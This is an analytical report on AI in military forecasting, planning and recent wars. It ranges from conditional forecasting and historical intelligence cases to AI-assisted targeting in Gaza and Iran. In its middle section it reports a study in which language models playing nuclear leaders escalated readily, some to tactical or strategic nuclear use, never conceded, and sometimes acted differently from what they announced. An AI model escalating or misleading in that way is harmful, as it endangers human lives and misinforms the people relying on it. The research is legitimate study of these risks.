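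Planners also usually need to know how their own actions would affect events, such as whether a war will start if they send an aircraft carrier. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts consulted for the article believed that AI had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters.

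Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Navies tend to send carriers to places where war is already likely, so a forecast that war is more probable if the carrier sails may reflect only the existing tension, not the carrier's effect on the risk of war. Researchers can't replay history to separate the two, so the Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on. This should show whether models can distinguish causes from signs, at least within a game.

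Forecasting systems may also fail when a field departs from its past patterns. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Astral Codex Ten notes that people and machines using this method have underestimated progress in AI year after year. Some experts see these misses as one large correlated error that need not recur, while others think the method suits the field badly. The method may also miss a surprise attack, because a government planning one has usually tried to make the weeks before it look normal.

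### Why an average can hide the cases that matter

Tournaments weight all questions roughly equally, but a government cares far more about some questions than others. Suppose a model and an analyst both answer 1,000 questions, of which 990 are routine and ten concern crises. On the routine questions, the model gives the outcome that occurs a probability of 82% and the analyst gives it 80%. The model's figure falls to 10% on the crisis questions, compared with 50% for the analyst.

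The model outscores the analyst by an average of about 0.8 points per question on the Metaculus scale, which lies between the gaps that separated Pros and bots in the two tournaments of 2026. Yet a government that replaced the analyst with the model would get almost no warning of any of the ten crises. The log score penalises confident errors heavily, but slightly better answers on the other 990 questions still outweigh ten such errors.

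Simple percentages are even more misleading. If there is one attack in ten years, an official who says every morning that no attack will come that day is right 99.97% of the time. An agency should score crisis questions separately, but ten cases are too few to show which of two good forecasters is better. By the time the agency had collected a hundred, both the models and the enemy would have changed.

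### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Real nuclear crises are rare, so researchers have turned to simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Stronger models have since been released.

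On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The models saw descriptions of their options but not the numerical scale behind them, which ran from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

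The models escalated readily. The table gives the share of games in which each reached a given level.

| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached strategic war twice, both times because the tournament's accident rule escalated a slightly less extreme action it had chosen. Gemini deliberately chose strategic war once. No model in the tournament chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

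Payne also measured how well the models predicted each other's moves. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. An average error of 85 is fairly small on a scale this long. The models' descriptions of their rivals were also perceptive. Claude, for example, identified GPT-5.2 as a bluffer that repeatedly did less than it had announced.

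These portraits failed when the scenario set a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, largely because they learned that it would not hit back, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns. Gemini cited the gap between what GPT-5.2 said and what it did, and forecast an all-out conventional effort for the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead launched an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule turned into full strategic war. In another game, Gemini wrote that the repeated false alarms might conceal a real strike but did not predict one.

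No one could have predicted this from the average error. A forecaster who misses by 30 points on fourteen turns and by 850 on the fifteenth also has an average error of about 85, the same as Claude's, but the fifteenth turn matters most to a leader who relies on the forecasts. Payne concludes that accurate intelligence did not reliably lead to accurate predictions, since the models identified the danger signs and still forecast restraint. Human analysts make this mistake too, so it doesn't prove that machines are worse. It does suggest that a model can read its opponent well and still fail to predict the decisive move.

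The experiment was small, at 21 games, and had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The instructions also described the leaders' characters, including one with a reputation for unpredictability, so some of the wild behaviour may come from the models playing their assigned roles.

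These games are more informative about how well models simulate foreign leaders, which is how the CIA has used its chatbot. They do not show that a model in a real command post would start a nuclear war. A simulator in which leaders never concede would have given almost no chance to Khrushchev's withdrawal of his missiles from Cuba in 1962, and could have led officials in Washington to conclude that only force would work. Because deadlines affected the models' behavior, analysts can take the easy precaution of running the same crisis under several time limits and wordings, and distrusting any forecast that changes greatly while the facts stay the same.

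### Plans are harder to mark than forecasts

A forecast can be checked against what happens, but most military plans can't be, because a staff carries out at most one plan and can't see how the others would have gone. The easiest things to measure about an AI planner are therefore its speed and the number of options it produces. For example, the headline of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a goal for speed but not for the quality of the options.

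A model's ability to break into computer networks is easier to test. On a practice network, an examiner can count how many steps the model completes towards a protected file without help, and failures are usually obvious immediately. This quick feedback also helps developers improve the model. But a spy agency also needs to stay unnoticed for months and tell real secrets from bait, and a test that ends when the model reaches the file doesn't measure either ability.

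*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, the alternative plans a staff presents to its commander. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, expects such systems to speed up planning and relieve overworked staffs. He fears that officers will trust the systems' numbers too much, and draws on the long history of attempts to calculate war.

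His main example is the "body count" of the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, wanted measurable progress, so units reported how many enemies they had killed and exaggerated the figures to please their superiors. Only 2% of American commanders later thought the body count was an effective measure of success. An AI planner that used such reports as data would produce plans faster, but they would be based on exaggerated figures.

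Gallitelli also recalls the mathematical combat models of the Cold War. A 1988 publication for the US Congress held that no such model could predict a real battle, because nobody can put a number on leadership, morale and tactical skill. This objection is weaker against language models, which can take some account of morale without a number for it by reading letters from the front, interrogation reports and generals' memoirs. To test how well they do this, planners would need examples of wars in which both morale and the result are known, and these are scarce.

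Having many options can also be a burden. If a model drafts 30 plans in ten seconds and an officer needs ten minutes to check each, the checking takes five hours. The staff could check only the plan that the model ranks first, but that plan is more likely than the others to contain an error that makes it look better than it is. If the model has overlooked a minefield on one route, for example, the plan that uses this route will look quicker and safer than it is and will rise in the ranking. The more plans the model compares, the more likely it is that such an error will determine which one ranks first.

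An officer under time pressure may not check a model's answer at all. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, can cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases and alert analysts catch four out of five of its errors. Then 1% of the answers that reach the commander are wrong. If a new model is right in 98% of cases, but the analysts trust it so much that they catch only one error in five, 1.6% of the answers that reach the commander are wrong.

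Analysts can reduce the danger by making their own estimate before they see the AI's. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI as another professional forecaster who helps him improve his predictions. *AIA Forecaster* found that combining the AI's forecasts with the market's beat the market alone, which shows that a second independent opinion can improve a forecast. But making a separate estimate takes time, and a commander who bought the system for its speed will be tempted to skip it.

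## Did earlier information advantages decide wars?

Tests of forecasting and planning can measure how good a model is, but not how much an army gains in war from knowing more than its enemy. The best evidence on that comes from wars before AI in which one side had a large information advantage. Such advantages shaped some campaigns but made little difference to others.

### Midway and the Atlantic

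In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read parts of Japan's main naval code. Japanese messages mentioned a coming attack on "AF", which the codebreakers took to be Midway, an atoll with an American air base. To check, the base announced by unencrypted radio that its fresh-water plant had failed. Soon afterwards a Japanese message reported that AF was short of water. (Magic was the American cover name for decrypted Japanese diplomatic messages, and many writers use it for naval ones too.)

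Admiral Chester Nimitz placed three aircraft carriers north-east of Midway, where the Japanese did not expect them. On 4 June 1942 American dive-bombers fatally damaged three of the four carriers in the Japanese force within minutes, and the fourth that afternoon. Nimitz lost one carrier. Without the codebreakers, he would have had no reason to send his carriers there. He also needed luck. Japanese fighters shot down most of the American torpedo planes, which scored no hits, and some of the dive-bombers found the Japanese fleet only because their leader followed a lone destroyer.

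Ultra was the British codename for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers, above all those of the German Enigma machine. Its effect is easiest to see in the Atlantic, because the Allies gained this intelligence, lost it and gained it again. Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, reports that German submarines, or U-boats, sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. That June, codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke the naval Enigma, and the British began to steer convoys around the waiting U-boats. Over the next six months, sinkings averaged 120,000 tons a month, about 970,000 tons less in total than at the earlier rate. Hinsley cites an estimate that 1.5 million tons, or 350 ships, were saved, which allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea.

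When the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the autumn of 1942, they used a new key that Bletchley could not read, and losses rose steeply. Bletchley broke it in December and losses fell again. But by March 1943 there were so many U-boats that convoys could no longer go around them. The Allies won that spring with stronger escorts, better radar, and aircraft that could finally cover the middle of the ocean. Ultra made these forces much more effective but could not have replaced them.

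Good intelligence did not always bring victory on land either. The defenders of Crete had full details of the German plan of attack in May 1941 and still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses on the Germans. Before the battle of Gazala in 1942, the British knew a month ahead that Rommel would attack but not how, and he beat them. Rommel had intelligence of his own, because the Germans were reading the cipher of the US military attaché in Cairo. By the battle of Alamein that October, the British knew Rommel's supply problems in detail, but Hinsley gives more weight to their superiority of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. In late 1944 the Allies suffered setbacks at Arnhem and in the Ardennes that they might have avoided by considering Ultra more carefully.

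Historians disagree about how much Ultra shortened the war. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, describes how the first disclosures in the 1970s led to claims that Ultra might have determined the outcome. Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley, rejects those claims. He argues that Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, and that the Allies would have won without it once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war. But he thinks that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942 and the U-boats would have lasted longer, so the Allies might have had to postpone the Normandy landings from 1944 to 1946. Other historians, such as John Keegan, give more credit to ships, aircraft and industry.

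Hinsley's argument is stronger about when the Allies would have landed than about when they would have won. A two-year delay in the invasion would not necessarily have prolonged the war by two years, because the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945 and the Red Army might have reached Berlin without a western front. Hinsley raises both possibilities and says nobody can settle them.

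### Kuwait and the Scud launchers

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. It began with air attacks that crippled Iraq's air defences and damaged its command network. Ground forces then moved secretly west, around the end of the Iraqi line, while other troops practised beach landings to suggest an attack from the sea. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, the air campaign lasted 43 days and the main ground campaign only the final 100 hours. The coalition lost about 240 of its 795,000 troops to the enemy, fewer than one in 3,000.

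The same aircraft and satellites did much worse against Iraq's Scuds, the ballistic missiles it fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition knew where the fixed launch sites were. The pseudonymous military writer secretaryrofdefenserock, in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, reports that the coalition destroyed or neutralised 64 of them in western Iraq within days, but that Iraq never tried to use them. Iraq fired from mobile launchers instead, 88 times.

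Satellites detected each launch and gave people in the target area six minutes' warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. The coalition therefore learned almost immediately where a launcher had been. But the launcher could be five miles away within ten minutes, which left a pilot 78 square miles to search, according to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. The search area grows with the square of the delay, so an aircraft that arrived after five minutes would have had about 20 square miles to search, and one that arrived after 20 minutes more than 300.

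American commanders announced during the war that they had destroyed 16 mobile launchers, according to Time. United Nations inspectors later found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed any. The hunt may still have reduced launches, because crews that spend most of their time hiding fire less often. An account on GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon website about the war, credits the hunt with cutting launches from five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterwards. Iraq may also have been saving missiles, and the launch rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The deadliest Scud attack killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks on 25 February, after more than five weeks of hunting.

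### A revolution in military affairs?

People had predicted a transparent battlefield long before 1991. *The Illusion of Transparency* traces the idea to the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet, who wrote a century ago that aircraft would make it impossible to move forces in secret. In the 1990s, many American officers and analysts thought this was coming true. They spoke of a "revolution in military affairs", in which long-range precision strikes would dominate war and the side with better information would win. Donald Rice, a former Air Force secretary whom Bloomgarden and Conetta quote, wrote that "air power technology caught up with air power theory" in the Gulf War. Admiral William Owens, the second-highest American officer in the mid-1990s, expected commanders to see nearly everything of military importance in an area 200 miles across.

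Their best evidence was the coalition's loss rate, which was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory. Every published forecast of losses had been at least three times too high, and most had been more than ten times too high, so something new seemed to have happened. In 1999, an air campaign over Kosovo also forced Serbia to concede. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that this strengthened American faith in air power, even though Kosovar forces were fighting on the ground.

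The political scientist Stephen Biddle disagreed. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that new technology produced such low losses only because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes and coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit them. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back. US Marines in tanks from the 1960s, without modern thermal sights, lost fewer tanks than the Army did with the latest model. And at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American equipment almost always lost to a resident force that simulated Soviet-made tanks and used them very well. (That force also knew the ground, which is an information advantage of its own.)

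Biddle then used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had made two important mistakes. They had put their tanks behind heaps of loose sand, which gave away their positions and didn't stop shells, and their outposts had failed to warn them that the Americans were coming. Biddle reran the battle without these mistakes, or without some of the Americans' advantages.

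| American side | Iraqi mistakes | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Exposed tanks and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | Exposed tanks | About 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed tanks and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed tanks | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Exposed tanks and no warning | 40 |
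| Poor formation | Exposed tanks and no warning | More than 25 |

Thermal sights let American gunners see through the sandstorm but not through earth, so if the Iraqi tanks stayed below ground level until their crews saw a target, the Americans had to come close before they could shoot at them. The value of information also depended on the other side's equipment. A warning did not help Iraqis in exposed positions when the Americans had thermal sights, but when the Americans lacked them, a warning raised American losses from 16 vehicles to 39.

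Biddle concludes that technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between two skilled ones. His book *Military Power* (2004) extends this argument to other modern wars and stresses cover, concealment, dispersion and close cooperation between different kinds of troops. If he is right, better information helps an army most against enemies it would probably have beaten anyway.

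Biddle (1997) reports and answers his critics' objections in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press thought that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough to win. Biddle replies that he wanted to explain the coalition's extremely low losses, and that its victory was never in doubt. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness", the coalition's better grasp of what was happening. Biddle points out that Iraqi attacks at Khafji and Burqan surprised the coalition, which still won both battles and inflicted heavy losses.

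The simulations are weaker evidence than they look in the table. They cover one battle, and the simulated Iraqis, with their mistakes corrected, fight as well as Americans in everything but equipment, which few armies could do. The two Iraqi mistakes Biddle identifies were also failures of information, since the defenders revealed where they were and didn't learn that an attack was coming. His results therefore count against the belief that better sensors guarantee victories with few losses, but not against the importance of information in general. The war itself is also limited evidence because, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm*, it did not rigorously test the coalition's weapons. Iraq used few electronic countermeasures and put up almost no fight in the air.

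### A simulated defeat and a real insurgency

In the summer of 2002, the US military tested some of the new ideas in Millennium Challenge, an exercise with more than 13,000 participants that cost about $250 million. The American side, Blue, had a large database on the politics, economy and forces of its opponent, Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. Blue knocked out Red's main communication lines, expecting Van Riper to switch to phones it could intercept, but he used motorcycle messengers and light signals. After Blue demanded his surrender, he attacked first with a mass of missiles and small boats and sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

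The controllers refloated the fleet and restricted what Red could do next, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Officials replied that they had troops and equipment for only a short time and could not end the exercise in its first days. Other defenders said that the simulation had put the ships too close to shore and modelled their defences poorly. One disputed simulation can't show that a real fleet would have sunk, but Red's use of messengers showed how an enemy can make an expensive interception system useless by no longer sending the signals it intercepts.

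A real enemy did much the same in Iraq. American and allied forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, and an insurgency followed. The Americans had drones, satellites and intercepts, and from 2007 the NSA's Real Time Regional Gateway got information to troops faster. They could also act on what they learned. Their special operations forces carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and about 300 in August 2006. In June 2006, after weeks of surveillance, an air strike killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

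The violence continued to rise, and 2007 was the deadliest year of the war for American troops. Insurgents looked like civilians, and their groups replaced their losses. When the Americans jammed the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, bomb-makers switched to wires and pressure plates. Violence fell later in 2007, after the United States had sent about 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda. The raids probably helped, but drones could not make Sunnis accept a government they distrusted. In 2014 the successor of al-Qaeda in Iraq captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities.

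### When knowing more paid

An information lead helped most when the enemy did not know about it, forces were ready to use it, the target could not change its habits quickly, and the aim was military rather than political. The table applies these conditions to real campaigns.

| Campaign | Enemy unaware? | Forces ready? | Target slow to change? | Military aim? | Did it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
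| Atlantic, late 1941 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Midway, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crete, 1941 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Gulf ground war, 1991 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scud hunt, 1991 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Little |
| Iraq after 2003 | No | Yes | No | No | Not enough |

Secrecy mattered mainly because an enemy who knows that someone is reading his messages will change his cipher. The British therefore often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over an Axis convoy before attacking it, so that the crews would blame the aircraft. Iraq's generals knew in 1991 that the coalition had satellites, but an army dug into the desert could do little about them in a few weeks, although a Scud crew needed only ten minutes to evade them. A state with better AI could not easily hide that it had good models, but it might hide what they had found in a rival's networks.

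The last condition separates success in battle from achieving the war's aims. Even the victory of 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power, and RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) says the United States handled the end of the war haphazardly. To retake Kuwait, the coalition had to destroy or drive out an army it could see from the air, whereas governing Iraq required the consent of millions of people.

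These conditions fit the cases partly because they were derived from them. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, and the six campaigns cover only five. No campaign in the table, for example, combines a slow target with a political aim, so the table can't show whether the targets' speed or the political aim did more to defeat American surveillance in Iraq. The pattern might also change with a different choice of cases, such as one that included the American tracking of Soviet submarines in the Cold War, or Israel's failure to foresee the attack of 7 October 2023 despite its far better surveillance.

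The side that knew more usually had other advantages. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition also had better aircraft and tanks, better-trained crews and more money. Rich states can afford both good intelligence and strong forces, so the better-informed side would often win even if its information contributed nothing. The Battle of the Atlantic provides the best evidence because losses changed as Bletchley gained and lost access to the same enemy's messages, but the number and location of the U-boats were changing too.

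Secrecy distorts the record further. As Hinsley explains, historians of the war could not mention Ultra until the 1970s, even when they described events it had shaped. Standard histories available in 1970 therefore left out Ultra as the main reason U-boats sank so much less shipping in late 1941. A similar source that is still classified may have shaped some later wars.

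## What have the wars fought with AI since 2022 shown?

Since 2022, militaries have used AI to sort sensor data, guide drones and choose targets, and the Israeli and American militaries have struck targets at a pace their staffs could hardly have sustained by hand. There is no good evidence that AI decided any of these wars, and little public evidence of any kind, because officials praise their systems without publishing results, the companies that build them have products to sell, and most of the detail comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

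### Ukraine, where both sides can see

In November 2023 Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wrote that the war had reached a stalemate, partly because each army could see what the other was doing. Small drones watched the front day and night, and by 2025 they made driving dangerous within roughly 10 to 20 kilometres of it. Both armies spread out, and soldiers moved in twos and threes, on foot or on motorcycles, and waited for fog to hide them. Russia, which did most of the attacking, gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and again in 2025.

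When both sides see better, the side that has to move suffers more, and that is usually the attacker. Suppose 100 vehicles have to cross ten kilometres of open ground, and the defender's drones destroy 10% of the remaining vehicles in each kilometre. About 35 arrive. Better drones would help the attacker find and destroy some of the defender's guns, but his vehicles would still be in plain view. If he could blind the defender's drones and cut the loss to 1% per kilometre, about 90 would arrive. Information superiority includes stopping the enemy from seeing, so it could make attacks succeed again.

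Drones and satellites never gave a complete view of the battlefield. Russian commanders had both, but Ukraine still surprised them when it broke through a thinly held part of their line near Kharkiv in September 2022, and again when it invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. A drone can show that troops are gathering, but not what they intend to do.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed. Ukrainian drones have used it to navigate, as Tech Brew notes, and to stay locked on a target through jamming. Alex Karp, head of the American software company Palantir, claimed in 2023 that his firm was responsible for most of Ukraine's targeting, but nobody outside the firm has been able to check this. Ukraine also received American intelligence. When Washington stopped sharing it for about a week in March 2025, Russian troops retook much of what Ukraine still held in Kursk. This looks a little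 like the Atlantic in 1942, when Britain lost access to the U-boats' messages, but the Russian offensive had begun before the pause, and a week is too short to separate the effect of the pause from that of the offensive already under way.

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post cites Ukraine and Israel as proof that the force that sees, understands and acts first will increasingly hold the decisive advantage. It gives no figures. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly, which fits the claim only if neither army has managed to be first for long. A better argument for AI is that it may have helped Ukraine's smaller army avoid defeat. But mines, artillery and millions of cheap human-piloted drones also helped, and they would have inflicted heavy losses on attackers even without AI.

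### The surprise of 7 October

Israel watched Gaza more closely than almost any army has watched an enemy. It had a fence with cameras, radar and remote-controlled guns, and it listened to Hamas's communications. On 7 October 2023, Hamas dropped explosives from small drones onto the cameras and guns and broke through the fence in dozens of places. The attackers killed some 1,200 people and took 251 hostages, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

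Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier. In the summer of 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas had rehearsed much of it, but her superiors thought the plan was beyond the group's abilities. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, traced the failure to a long-held belief that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a major war. The commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit was enthusiastic about AI and had written a book on teams of humans and machines in 2021, but this didn't prevent the failure.

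Better AI might not have prevented the surprise. The analyst had already connected the stolen plan with the rehearsal, and officers overruled her. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, Israel had the data but lacked the judgement. A model that read everything might also have connected the odd signals of the last night, when Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards. But if it had learned from years of Israeli assessments, it might well have reproduced the officers' belief. A more sensitive alarm that gave one false warning a month would give 120 in ten years, and by then few officers would evacuate a border town because of it.

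### Finding enough targets in Gaza

In the war that followed the 7 October attack, the Israeli army used AI to suggest what to bomb. One system, the Gospel, proposed buildings. A former chief of staff has said that a system of this kind produced around 100 targets a day during an eleven-day war in 2021, up from about 50 per year previously, but that figure doesn't measure what the system did after 7 October. The army says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the later war, or about 430 a day, but it did not say how many of these AI had proposed.

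In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, and that a check of a sample had found the system wrong in about 10% of cases. At those rates, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, and about 3,700 of the people listed would not be militants. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

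Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls the 10% a "false positive rate", which would normally mean the share of civilians whom the system wrongly marks. In a population of more than two million, that would be some 200,000 people, far more than were on the list, so the figure must be the share of marked people who were not militants. It leaves out civilians who died beside a correctly identified militant. The officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 such deaths for a junior fighter. Commanders set that limit, and a more accurate model would not have changed it.

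Israel could have bombed Gaza heavily without AI, since Hamas had no air force and almost no air defences. AI probably let Israel keep bombing at that rate for longer, because in earlier wars in Gaza its air force had run out of targets. Israel's government had promised to destroy Hamas, but having more targets did not achieve this. A ceasefire in October 2025 left the group in control of part of the territory. The Times of Israel reports that by 1 December 2026 the Israeli government had only just approved a pilot deployment of foreign peacekeepers, with the goal of disarming Hamas.

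### Twelve days in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and killed much of its high command and several nuclear scientists within hours. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, attacked air defences and missile launchers with drones they had smuggled into the country. Israeli aircraft were soon flying over Tehran with little opposition. American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later.

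Israeli intelligence officers told journalists anonymously that AI had helped them sift large amounts of data and choose whom and what to attack, but they gave no figures. AI may well have helped them find where generals slept more quickly, but people had to recruit the agents, hide the drones and fly the aircraft. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences the previous October. Human agents and air superiority are therefore enough to explain most of what happened, and AI could have been anything from a convenience to a necessity for attacking so many people at once.

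The military success was large, but it did not settle the dispute. International inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium, and eight months later Israel and the United States attacked again.

### How Maven works

In that second war the United States used the Maven Smart System on a large scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research organisation, describes the system using Pentagon demonstrations and documents from Palantir, which builds it. The software puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 it used 179 sources for Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East. Image models draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, compares the available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Staff used to transfer each detection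 by hand between eight or nine systems.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, says that analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software cut the gathering to 70%, they would have ten times as much time for analysis, even if the software were no better than they were at interpreting images.

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can do the work of 2,000. CSIS traces it to exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Tech Brew applies the same figure to the war in Iran, but no published evidence supports it there.

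Maven later gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which CSIS says lets users question the system in ordinary language and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. CSIS also mentions reports that American forces used Claude through a Palantir system when they captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The reports don't establish what Claude did, so they are evidence that the armed forces used a frontier model but not that it helped.

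### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American part, Operation Epic Fury, said that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions. He did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, named Maven and said that US forces had used it to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but the Pentagon declined to give examples of what Maven had done, as Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports.

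The claims about Claude come from the press. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post, whose unnamed sources said that Maven, with Claude, had suggested "hundreds of targets", supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the same newspaper for about 1,000 targets, the number American forces struck that day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) is more sceptical. It describes Claude as an add-on that helps users work with Maven's other parts, most of which predate language models, and says Claude doesn't recommend targets directly.

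By June, another company's model was getting some of the credit. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* (2026) reports a sworn statement in which Stanley praised the efficiency of a Grok model. The government filed the statement in an environmental lawsuit to protect the power supply of Grok's maker, xAI. But Stanley credited Maven with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, and the government had acknowledged in March that operations linked to the war still used Claude.

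Official totals give a rough idea of the pace. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) counts more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Stanley's statement covers the first four days. Cooper gave a total of 5,500 on 11 March, and U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 11,000 by 28 March.

| Days of the war | New targets struck (approx.) | Per day |
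|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–4 | 1,000 | 330 |
| 5–12 | 3,500 | 440 |
| 13–29 | 5,500 | 320 |
| 30–38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The figures are rounded, and officials may not have counted the same way each time. Still, the pace was highest on the first day, for which planners could prepare a list in advance, and stayed far below that afterwards, even though Maven was finding targets throughout. Central Command also counted about 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, or roughly one target per flight. Aircraft, weapons and the supply of worthwhile targets therefore probably limited the campaign more than the speed of the software did. President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target", but American forces struck about 7,500 more targets after that.

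Estimates of how much faster this was than earlier wars differ. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase in Iraq in 2003, which suggests that the Americans could already strike several hundred a day. These estimates can't both be right if they count the same thing. The tenfold figure may describe how fast a staff processes targets, in which case it is weak evidence of how many more an air force can hit.

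Other figures measure only how much people used the system, not whether the plans they made with it were good. Breaking Defense reports a one-day peak of about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. If the system has about 80,000 users, as CSIS estimates, that is an average of 250,000 tokens each, about what a heavy civilian user consumes.

### The school in Minab

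On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Nearly everything publicly known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 satellite images showed walls between the two, and a year later they showed a football pitch and painted play areas. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as military. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, before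 the war Maven helped staff cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and nobody from the Pentagon's shrunken civilian-protection teams reviewed the site.

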